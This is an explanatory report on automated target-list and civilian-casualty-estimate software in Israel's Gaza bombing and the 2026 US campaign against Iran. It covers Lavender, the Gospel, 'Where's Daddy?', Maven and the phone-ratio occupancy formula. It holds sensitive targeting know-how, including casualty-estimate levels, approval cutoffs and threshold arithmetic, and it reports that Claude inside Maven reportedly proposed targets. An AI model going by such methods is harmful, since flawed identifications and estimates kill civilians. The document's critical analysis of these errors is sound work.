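# Automated target lists and automated civilian casualty estimates in high-speed bombing campaigns

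## The two judgments behind an air strike

Targeting is the process of choosing what to attack and which weapon to use. For most of the history of air power, analysts did this by hand, using photographs, intercepted messages and informants' reports. Some militaries now use software for two parts of the work. One kind of program produces a target list of people, buildings or sites proposed for attack. Another forecasts the civilian deaths and damage that a planned strike would cause. Officers call this forecast a collateral damage estimate. Israel used both kinds of program in its bombing of Gaza from October 2023. The United States used AI tools to help find targets in its air campaign against Iran, which began in February 2026. According to the White House, US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign.

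Before any planned strike, officers must judge whether the target is lawful and how many civilians the attack would harm. The two kinds of software correspond to these two judgments. Whether a target is lawful depends on who a person is or what a building is used for, while the harm to civilians depends on who else is nearby, how the walls would hold up, and how the bomb explodes. An officer can get either judgment right and the other wrong.

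### The legal rules

Both questions come from the law of war, and three of its rules matter here.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. A civilian loses this protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Attackers may not target a house or a school unless the enemy has put it to military use.

If the target is lawful, attackers must then judge proportionality. They must not strike if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they expect to gain. The rule sets no numerical limit, so ten expected civilian deaths might be lawful in one strike and unlawful in another.

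Before a strike, attackers must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. This means doing what they reasonably can to verify the target, and choosing the weapon, timing and method that reduce civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive.

### The conventional sequence

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a targeting manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, divides the US version of the process into six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment after the strike. Some phases can run at the same time.

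Target development comes first in practice. Analysts break an enemy system such as air defence into radars, missile sites, fuel stores and communications, and ask which parts matter most to the commander's aims. They open an electronic folder for each candidate and fill it in three stages (basic, intermediate and advanced) until they have enough intelligence to support an attack operationally and legally. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places. The Pentagon has a 230-page manual on target development alone. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) notes that the manual warns in bold type that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

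The next step is vetting, in which intelligence agencies outside the command check whether the analysts have correctly described what the target is and does. Even in this slow process, the Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and advise against doing it for every target, because that would strain the agencies and draw attention away from the riskiest cases. The commander may also proceed despite an agency's doubts. Validation, however, is compulsory. A board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's orders on when it may use weapons.

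Specialists then choose a weapon, a fuse and an aim point, using models that account for the target's size, shape and hardness. The collateral damage estimate is made in the same phase, because a smaller bomb, or one that explodes underground, endangers a smaller area. Planners may go back and forth between the weapon choice and the estimate several times.

A military lawyer advises on the law and the rules of engagement, and the commander approves, rejects or amends the prioritised target list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say explicitly that a decision to strike must not rest on "quantified casualty estimates alone".

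Hours or days may pass between approval and attack. Before releasing a weapon, the people carrying out the strike have to identify the target again, confirm its location and ask whether hitting it still serves the purpose. After the strike, assessors examine the damage to the target, the weapon's performance and the harm to civilians. Planners can learn from this review whether their estimates were accurate. A speaker quoted in Defense Daily pointed out that if US planners systematically underestimate civilian deaths, a recalibration could correct the error. That recalibration requires reliable counts of the dead.

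The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which planners know the target in advance. For targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, officers go through shortened versions of the same steps. The same general standards apply, but the file on the target may contain less information.

### How US planners estimate civilian harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is the most detailed public account of the second judgment. Its successor is classified, according to Defense Daily, so outsiders have to rely on the 2015 version.

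The method starts from five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or way of attacking reduce the harm and still achieve the objective? If not, how many civilian casualties should the commander expect? Is that harm excessive, or must a higher level of command decide?

Analysts estimate the risk to civilians by working through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area by measuring a set radius outward from the target. If the area contains no civilian object, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can normally stop. Otherwise they move up a level, which uses a smaller hazard area and places tighter restrictions on how the crew may attack. The radius at level 1 is wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. Through level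 3, the aim is to keep the chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing in the open below 10 percent. At level 4, analysts assume that civilians are indoors and that the bomb will explode below ground or inside the target building, and they limit expected structural damage to neighbouring buildings to less than 1 percent.

Only at level 5 do analysts estimate a number of people. The arithmetic is short:

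expected casualties = floor area × share of the building affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor

The Joint Chiefs of Staff give an example of a building with 1,500 square feet of floor, a quarter of which (375 square feet) is affected. If the building holds eight people per 1,000 square feet at night, a number invented here for illustration, three people are in the affected part. That number is multiplied by a casualty factor of either 1.0 or 0.25, depending mainly on whether people are outdoors or indoors and how close they are to the blast, so the estimate is 3 or 0.75 casualties. Because the terms are multiplied together, if twice as many people are at home as the planners assumed, the true figure is twice the estimate.

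Occupancy is the least certain part of a civilian casualty estimate. The default figure comes from a regional table of typical densities for each kind of building by day and by night. Analysts replace it when they have better information, such as observations of people's daily movements. Otherwise, the estimate assumes typical occupancy for that kind of building, even though the building may be hosting a wedding or sheltering three displaced families.

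The analyst then compares the result with a civilian casualty limit, the highest number of expected civilian deaths at which an officer of a given rank may approve a strike. Its name in the 2015 instruction is the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value". A strike above the limit needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated that authority. US doctrine dropped these cutoff values in 2018, and Defense Daily reported disagreement over the change. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Joint Chiefs' chairman, argued that a set value at least forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths they would accept. The Pentagon responded that its estimation process is rigorous and that it updates the method regularly.

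The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge the method's weaknesses. It leaves out pedestrians and passing cars whose presence nobody can predict, weapon malfunctions, and secondary explosions from stored fuel or ammunition. Estimates are "perishable", and an analyst who lacks imagery less than 90 days old must tell the commander about the extra risk. When time is short, aircrew or a forward observer can make a "field" estimate, typically a verbal call, which the Joint Chiefs class as a degraded form of the method. Nobody may present a level 5 figure as a precise casualty count.

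The most important limitation for automated targeting appears in a footnote, which attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentifying the target. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites research on more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to the same cause. The collateral damage analyst confirms that someone has identified the target but does not repeat the identification, and cannot find a mistake in it from a table of blast radii. For example, an analyst might estimate that a strike on a suspected commander will kill three civilians. If he is actually a shopkeeper, the estimate may be exactly right for the people around him, but the strike would kill four civilians without the military advantage that was supposed to justify the deaths.

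### What slow work allowed

Israel used to research senior targets in Gaza one by one. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) until January 2023, said in an interview that the IDF had previously produced 50 targets a year (about one a week). Just Security's *Unhuman Killings*, an analysis from the war's third month, quotes the interview.

At such a pace, several people have a chance to catch an error. One analyst can establish who the man is while another works out where he sleeps and who lives with him. A lawyer can question both findings, and a commander can send the file back. If phone records put the man in one house and an informant puts him in another, someone has time to notice and find out why. An independent check can expose such conflicts because it uses different data and assumptions from the result it tests. The labour involved also limited who got onto the list.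 Junior fighters were seldom worth the effort, and Just Security argued that AI removes that constraint.

People can get these judgments wrong. US forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, and ten civilians, seven of them children, in a strike there in August 2021. Crootof blames both on confirmation bias, with operators reading ambiguous information as evidence for what they already believed. Adding people helps little if they all look at the same ambiguous information with the same expectation.

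### Coupling and tempo

Coupling means that the output of automated target selection feeds directly into an automated civilian casualty estimate, and approval depends on comparing that estimate with a preset limit. Suppose one program proposes a man and his address, and a second estimates that a strike there would kill four civilians. The limit for the officer on duty is five, so the strike can go ahead. If the estimate were six, the officer would have to refer the strike upward, or planners would look for a smaller bomb or a different hour. No one is required to check again whether the man is a fighter. Coupling is a matter of degree, and it is considerably looser when an analyst re-examines the identification between the two calculations.

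How often that happens depends partly on tempo, the number of targets that a force proposes, approves or strikes per hour or day. Kochavi said that in the 2021 Gaza war "this machine" produced 100 new targets a day, half of which the IDF attacked. In the first 27 days of the war that began in October 2023, the IDF reported more than 12,000 targets, or roughly 440 a day. Reviewing each one for an hour would take about 55 analysts working eight-hour shifts, whereas one analyst could spend a full working week on each target if there were only 50 a year.

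These figures overstate what the software did on its own, because the 50 is a yearly total that presumably covers long quiet periods, and armies add staff and take more risks in wartime. Reviewers are still under pressure, however. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told NPR that when targeting speeds up like this, reviews leave people less and less room for judgment.

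Speed can also make estimates more reliable, because a shorter gap between estimate and strike should leave less time for people to move. Israeli officials have said that AI makes their estimates more accurate and reduces targeting errors. An army doesn't have to use the time it saves on more targets. Just Security recommended using it for pauses and closer review instead.

All of this can happen with decision-support software, which recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. The idea is older than the current AI tools. CICDE (2014), the French military's joint doctrine centre, described collateral damage estimation itself as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets after activation without a further human decision. Israeli and US officials classify their own targeting software as decision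 support, including Israel's Lavender (which lists people) and Gospel (which lists buildings and other sites) and the US platform Maven. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security concluded that it would probably not cover a program like the Gospel, which is neither fully autonomous nor a weapon.

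## How target lists are generated and how their length is set

Before October 2023, the Israeli army would bomb a man at home with his family only if he was a senior commander. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, in which militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. The target list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands. Intelligence staff could not compile the list by hand because they had not routinely tracked junior fighters and did not know who those fighters were.

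This account comes from +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), in which six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described their work in the war. Most of what outsiders know about the program Lavender comes from these officers, and the IDF disputes much of it. If the officers are right, the army decided to pursue junior men before it turned to software to carry out that decision.

### Lavender

Lavender scores people using surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The officers did not fully list the data, but a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar "target machine" that would draw on phone contacts, photographs, social media connections and battlefield information. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months, or moving house often could raise a person's rating.

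Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool is either Lavender or another program with the same underlying technology. The tool uses positive unlabelled learning, in which developers supply one set of people they already regard as militants and a much larger set nobody has classified. The program identifies which characteristics distinguish the first set, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble it. Since nobody has confirmed who in the larger set is a civilian, developers cannot use the training data to measure directly how often the program mistakes a civilian for a militant.

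The system rates almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100. Officers choose a threshold and put everyone rated above it on the target list. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the commander of the unit's AI centre said in a 2023 lecture.

The ratings also depend on whom the developers labelled as militants in the training data. One officer who had worked with the data science team said that the examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. Including them makes people with ordinary civilian communication patterns more likely to score highly. Officers also described mistaken identifications of militants' relatives, men who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned.

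### The 90 percent sample

At first, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found 90 percent of them correct. The army then approved it for general use. After that, the officers said, they had to treat its identifications almost as orders and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer said the remaining human check took about 20 seconds per target.

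A sample of several hundred is large enough for a rough estimate, since with 300 names the margin of sampling error would be about three and a half percentage points either way. A bigger uncertainty is what the checkers counted as correct. The magazine describes the test as one of "affiliation with Hamas", but a senior officer it calls B. said the other 10 percent were not in the military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so a clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the checkers counted such people as correct, fewer than 90 percent of the sample were militants.

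The result also applies only to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample. An invented example shows why. Suppose 30,000 of 1,000,000 adults are militants. A strict threshold finds 60 percent of the militants and wrongly marks 0.2 percent of everyone else. A looser one finds 80 percent and wrongly marks 1 percent of everyone else.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Names added by loosening |
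|---|---|---|---|
| Militants | 18,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| Other people | 1,940 | 9,700 | 7,760 |
| Total names | 19,940 | 33,700 | 13,760 |
| Share correct | 90% | 71% | 44% |

An error rate of 1 percent wrongly marks 9,700 people because it applies to 970,000, while the program has only 30,000 militants to find. Loosening the threshold makes the list about 70 percent longer and multiplies the number of wrongly marked people by five. The last column shows that more than half of the additional people are not militants, which matters most to an officer who has used up the strict list and wants more names. A check of the strict list would have correctly found that 90 percent of the people on it were militants, but it would not have revealed the higher share of errors among the added names.

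B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors constantly demanded more targets. At times the army also used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and the program's list then included police officers and civil defence workers. By his account, the length of the list depended partly on how many targets the air force could strike that day, a number unrelated to how many militants there were or how good the evidence was against each one.

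A list can also become less accurate while the threshold stays the same. The features in the Unit 8200 commander's book include frequent changes of phone and address, and war forces civilians to change both. If this raised the share of civilians wrongly marked in the example from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, the strict list would fall from 90 to 82 percent correct. An accuracy check done in October would have to be repeated to detect such a change in November.

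### What the figure of 37,000 counts

Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. B. called this the peak and said the number changed all the time, depending on the definition used. The people marked were potential targets, and many of them may never have been attacked.

The officers did not say that the sample came from the same threshold as the peak of 37,000 people. If it did, a 10 percent error rate would mean that Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At the error rate of the looser list in the example, the number would be more than 10,000.

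The officers also disagree about timing. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, and that the army then stopped to save bombs. Yet the army reportedly approved general use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, and another officer said that tens of thousands of its names were added to tracking programs some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. The two officers may have seen different parts of the operation. If E. is right, most of the 37,000 names never led to a strike, and the figure is a poor guide to how many people died because of the program.

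### The Gospel

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes places to attack. According to Human Rights Watch, these include the family homes of suspected militants, military sites such as tunnels, and "power targets". Current and former intelligence analysts told the press that power targets are civilian structures the army attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas.

The IDF has not published a list of the program's data sources. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), an NPR report, Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America suggested that they could include phone messages, satellite images, drone footage and seismic sensors. By the IDF's account, the program combines separate datasets and flags objects that may have a military connection, which an analyst then researches. In a plausible account from Elliott's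 *Expedient or Reckless?*, the program flags a building if several intelligence reports about one militant mention it, and in Gaza that building would often be his family's home.

Aviv Kochavi's figure of 100 new targets a day in 2021 was the output of the whole Targeting Directorate, which has hundreds of officers and soldiers as well as software, according to his interview in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. That is about 700 times the earlier rate he gave, 50 a year. But in 2022 he said the directorate found as many targets in a month as it once found in a year, a twelvefold gain, according to JNS's *IDF identifies as many targets in a month as it did*. Tal Mimran, the Hebrew University lecturer, gave NPR an estimate between the two. He thought that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and related programs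 could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, at least 50 times the rate. The wartime surge in 2021 probably explains part of the difference.

Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, doubted early on that the Gospel could produce finished targets by itself. He argued in RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* that this would require it to take in many kinds of data, judge the reliability of each item, combine the data with existing records and write a usable target file, reportedly including an estimate of civilian deaths. He knew of no deployed military system that came close to doing all this. He thought it much more likely that software picked out patterns in the data and people built the targets. A November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine had described the Gospel as generating targets "almost automatically".

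### "Where's Daddy?"

To bomb a person on a target list, the military also needs a location. Israel's surveillance databases link each person in Gaza to a family house, and "Where's Daddy?" is one of several programs that track the phones of people on the list. When a phone appears to enter the house, the program alerts a targeting officer, who can then mark the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details. It also warned that phone location is too imprecise for such strikes, and that a phone does not reliably show where its owner is when people are losing, sharing and replacing phones.

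Officers decided how many people to track. +972 Magazine reported that in the first two weeks they entered several thousand, including members of Hamas's Nukhba special forces, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had crossed into Israel on October 7. Later they added everyone whom Lavender had marked. One officer said that he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he told the magazine. The extra names, like the lower threshold, were a response to a shortage of targets.

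### The Israeli military's denial

In April 2024, the IDF told the Guardian that it does not use AI that identifies terrorists "or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of operatives the army could attack. IDF (2024), a longer statement updated in October 2026, says that an entry in the database can never be the sole ground for targeting someone. It says a trained analyst must examine the intelligence, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

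Even if these rules exist, they may not reflect what happened in October 2023. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks both sides may be telling the truth, with the IDF describing what the tools were designed to do and the officers describing how their units used them under pressure. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment below the article that claims from unnamed sources should be treated with extreme caution, and that the IDF could equally have used the technology to reduce harm. He is right that nobody outside the IDF can fully check the officers' claims. But the IDF's denial that it uses predictive AI is hard to reconcile with the presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI spoke openly about software for finding new terrorists.

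Sylvia partly changed his mind in a second commentary, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. He wrote that the reports about Lavender had challenged many assumptions, and that the high number of strikes suggested people were not thoroughly analysing every target, though he still considered the facts contested. He argued that the technology could have made identification more accurate if the army had set a high threshold and confirmed each result with other intelligence, but that a low threshold could produce "an effectively indiscriminate campaign". He also saw no sign that the IDF was using the results of its strikes to correct its models, so the same mistakes could recur.

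### Maven Smart System

The US equivalent covers more of the process. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to label objects in drone video, and the data company Palantir now builds its main product, the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description. In 2024, the US headquarters for the Middle East fed the system data from 179 sources. Maven's sources overall include satellite and drone images, radar and intercepted communications. Image-recognition models search the images for vehicles, buildings and other objects, and the system draws a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

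The user selects a target, and the program lists the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff once had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

Users can also ask for lists by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank the entries by strategic importance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how the system can process damage reports after an attack and produce a new list within minutes. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who heads the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping, said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven matched the performance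 of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. These figures measure speed and staffing, not the accuracy of the lists. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets.

### How much Claude mattered

In late 2024, Palantir added Anthropic's large language model, Claude, to Maven. According to a former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS, such models let analysts query the data in ordinary language, draft courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of image detections.

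The Washington Post, citing two unnamed people, reported a more direct role in Iran. It said that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises the report, and Reece (2026) quotes the passage with the attribution on his blog. Separately, an anonymous US official credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

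heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that Claude apparently had no decisive part in selecting the target in the strike on a school in Minab, contrary to early accounts, and pointed instead to an outdated military database. That report concerns a single target, so it does not rule out a large role for Claude elsewhere. The Post's description does not separate Claude's contribution from that of Maven's older image-recognition and ranking software. As of March 5, 2026, the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

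The Pentagon has since moved to drop Anthropic, which refused a contract clause allowing "any lawful use" of its model. If Maven produces target lists just as quickly with another company's model, Claude was probably not essential, although language models in general might be.

### Maven becomes permanent

On March 9, 2026, during the bombing of Iran, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The change was due by the end of September, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. He also moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's digital and AI office and made the Army responsible for future contracts. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion platform for fiscal year 2027.

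Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems.

### What the strike counts measure

Strike counts are weak evidence of how many targets software proposed. In Gaza, the Israeli Air Force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war, or 36 an hour, but some were probably known sites that the army had approved before it began.

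It is unclear whether the IDF's figure of more than 12,000 targets in 27 days counts targets identified or targets struck. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* uses it for targets identified in its headline and for targets struck in its text. The article also says that the Targeting Directorate started the war with several thousand targets, tripled its list and produced about 150 new targets a day. That rate would add about 4,000 targets in 27 days, but tripling a list to 12,000 would require adding 8,000. Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, according to an NPR report excerpted in OODA Loop's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

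The Washington Post reported that US forces struck 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, and CSIS puts the number at more than 1,000. Planners were already using Maven to propose targets before the war, so this count of targets hit reflects how many aircraft and missiles were ready as well as how fast planners could choose targets. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but experts cited by RTÉ put it at only about twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, when Maven did not exist. Although the two comparisons may use different baselines, the second makes it hard to attribute a tenfold rise in strikes to software.

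The White House supplied the later figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. It said all were legitimate military targets, but the New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Klare lists three of the White House's categories, which together account for about 5,000 of the targets: more than 2,000 command-and-control, 1,500 air defence and 1,450 industrial.

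## How the number of civilians in a building is calculated

In earlier wars in Gaza, Israeli intelligence staff spent a lot of time checking how many people were in a house before the air force bombed it, and recorded the number in the target's file. According to officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, software largely replaced this work after October 7. The software took the number of people who had lived in the house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seemed to have left.

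In December 2024, The New York Times described the same method in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* and called it a "crude statistical model". According to a summary in Nukta, the newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped select targets.

### The formula

The army divides Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis of the method, sets out the steps. An automatic system uses signals from cellphone towers to estimate how many phones are active in each sector. The army compares current phone and Wi-Fi use with the prewar level and treats the result as the share of residents who are still there. Officers then assume that people left each building at the same rate as they left the sector:

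estimate = prewar residents × current use ÷ prewar use

Suppose a house had 10 residents before the war, and the number of active phones in its sector has fallen from 1,000 to 500. The estimate is 10 × 500 ÷ 1,000, or five people. Officers told +972 Magazine that the software calculated the prewar figure from the size of the building and a list of its residents. They also said the results weren't always whole numbers. For a house in the same sector with seven prewar residents, the estimate would be 3.5.

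Two other terms in the US formula, the share of the building affected and the casualty factor, would have made little difference to estimates for strikes on junior militants in Gaza. Three officers told the magazine that the army used only unguided bombs on them, to save more expensive weapons, and one said that this usually meant bringing down the whole house on everyone inside. When that happens, the expected number of deaths is close to the number of people at home.

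On October 13, 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. The military also used the phone map to follow their movement south, on large screens at its southern headquarters in Beersheba. Red marked crowded sectors, and green and yellow marked relatively empty ones. According to Human Rights Watch, the system reportedly tracked more than a million phones, and Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha told the New York Times that the system was not "100 percent perfect" but gave officers the information they needed to make a decision.

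A rough count is enough to show whether a neighbourhood has mostly emptied, but estimating how many people are in one house is much harder. The officers who spoke to the magazine described the program that made these household estimates as similar to the evacuation map, so it may have been separate software that used the same kind of data.

### Why a sector average fails for a single house

In a hypothetical sector of 100 houses with 10 residents each, half of the 1,000 people leave and the other 500 gather in 20 of the houses, 25 to a house. The formula estimates five people in every house. Its total of 500 for the sector is correct, but its estimate is five too high for each of the 80 empty houses and 20 too low for each of the occupied ones.

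The army often chose a house because tracking software indicated that a wanted man had just come home. A house that a man returns to at night is more likely than most to have his family in it, so the sector average will tend to be too low for these houses, even if the phone data are perfect. If the army bombed houses at random, the errors would instead cancel out over many strikes.

Some buildings also hold more people during a war, because families whose homes have been destroyed move in with relatives and people gather in whichever buildings seem safest. One officer told +972 Magazine that there was "no connection" between the people in a home during the war and those listed there before it. He said the army once bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

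Another case shows how crowded a single building could become. On October 29, 2024, an Israeli strike hit a five-storey apartment building owned by the Abu Naser family in Beit Lahia, in northern Gaza. In an NPR investigation carried by The Public's Radio, the family said more than 200 people had gathered there that night. Airwars, a London-based group that monitors civilian harm in war, identified at least 126 of the dead by name. The military said it had targeted a spotter on the roof who posed a threat to its troops. A strike of that kind may not have involved the phone model, so the case is not evidence that its estimates fail.

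The formula counts newcomers only through their phones, which add to current use in the sector, and it spreads them evenly over all the buildings there. When phone use is below the prewar level, the ratio is less than one, so the estimate for a house is always lower than its prewar number of residents. In an evacuated part of the north, this would be true even of a house that had taken in four more families. In the south, where displaced people arrived in large numbers, the ratio could rise above one, and the formula would then add people to every house, including those that had taken in nobody.

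### What phones miss

Before the war, Gaza had fewer than half as many mobile subscriptions as people. This doesn't by itself make the estimate too low, because the formula compares current phone use with earlier use. If whole families leave together, the ratio will be right even though the children never had phones.

The estimate becomes inaccurate when phone owners and other people leave at different rates. A house might hold four adults who have phones and six children who don't. If two of the adults leave and the children stay with the other two, phone use in the house halves. If the same happens across the sector, the formula gives five people for a house that still holds eight. It would also undercount elderly and disabled people who cannot travel if their relatives left with the phones. Just Security notes that nobody outside the military knows whether the model accounts for these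 groups.

Power cuts introduce another error, which makes the estimates too low. Israel cut the electricity lines into Gaza, the territory's only power station ran out of fuel, and the war badly damaged the telephone network. The system treats a phone with a flat battery the same as one whose owner has left. If half of a sector's people leave and half of the remaining phones are dead, phone use falls to 25 percent of its earlier level, and the estimate for a house of 10 falls to 2.5, when on average five people remain. Unlike the clustering errors, these errors don't cancel out across a sector, because an outage can only make the sector look emptier. An analyst could correct for this by using the last reading before the power failed, but it isn't clear whether anyone did.

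The system can also put phones in the wrong sector, because it estimates a phone's position roughly from the towers the phone can reach. Suppose two neighbouring sectors each had 1,000 active phones before the war and have 400 now, and the system places 100 phones from the first sector in the second. The ratios should both be 40 percent but come out at 30 and 50 percent. A house of 10 then gets an estimate of three people in the first sector and five in the second, instead of four. Damage to the network probably makes such errors more common, because phones that lose their nearest tower connect to one further away.

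### The ten-year-old census

The other half of the formula, the number of prewar residents, may have been out of date as well. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the Israeli military's public evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake. For each of the 620 blocks, the data included population figures, civilian movements, the Israeli military's presence, a running total of attacks, and the surnames of the largest extended families. The Israeli troop locations in the data matched those of mid-November 2023.

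The population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census. Just Security points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after that census. If the army used a count without those children, its estimate would be roughly a quarter too low even before it applied the phone ratio. A house with 12 residents might be counted as having nine, and in a half-empty sector the estimate would be 4.5 instead of six.

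It is uncertain whether this happened. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or what the military used it for, although it closely resembled press descriptions of the evacuation map and seemed to include projections of civilian harm. The figures covered whole blocks, whereas the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described a list of residents for each house, which the army may have kept more up to date. The census finding is strong evidence that the military's planning systems contained old population data, but weaker evidence about the number entered for any particular home.

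### The Malaka house

On November 16, 2023, an Israeli air strike destroyed the home of the Malaka family in Zeitoun, a neighbourhood of Gaza City. According to the New York Times, 16 people had lived there before the war and 52 were there when the bomb fell. Survivors counted at least 42 dead. According to a Palestinian memorial page archived by Airwars, the strike came without warning and killed 16-year-old Ahmed Malaka and 39 other members of the family. Khattab (2023), in *Israeli Forces Slaughter 41 Members of One Family*, reported that Gaza's health ministry had published the names of 41 people killed.

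The phone ratio for the sector that day isn't public. If use had fallen to 20 percent of the prewar level, which is plausible for a neighbourhood under evacuation orders, the formula would give 16 × 0.2, or about three people, one-sixteenth of the number in the house.

The large error came from the formula's assumption that only people who had lived in the house before the war could be in it. Better phone data would not have fixed this. Even if every phone in the sector had still been active, the formula would have given 16, less than a third of the 52 people present.

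The phone network was also down at the time. If the system took the lack of phone signals to mean that people had left, the ratio would have been close to zero. An officer who knew about the outage could have rejected the estimate, but could not have replaced it by searching for the residents' phones one at a time, because they had no network to connect to.

### What slower checks could find

The usual alternative to the sector average was to trace each resident's phone, which the New York Times reported took more than an hour. Tracing has the advantage of measuring the right household. If a family of 10 has stayed in a half-empty sector, a search for their phones should find them at home, and the estimate will be 10 instead of the five that the sector average would give.

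But an officer who searches only for the listed residents will miss their guests. Even with a working network, such a search would have found at most 16 people in the Malaka house. To find any guests, the officer would also have had to look for unfamiliar phones at the address.

Watching the house by drone doesn't depend on a list or a phone network. An operator can see people carrying in mattresses, children playing outside, or three families' washing on the roof. But the operator can't see people who stay indoors, so a short look at a quiet building proves very little. The operator needs hours of footage, preferably from different times of day.

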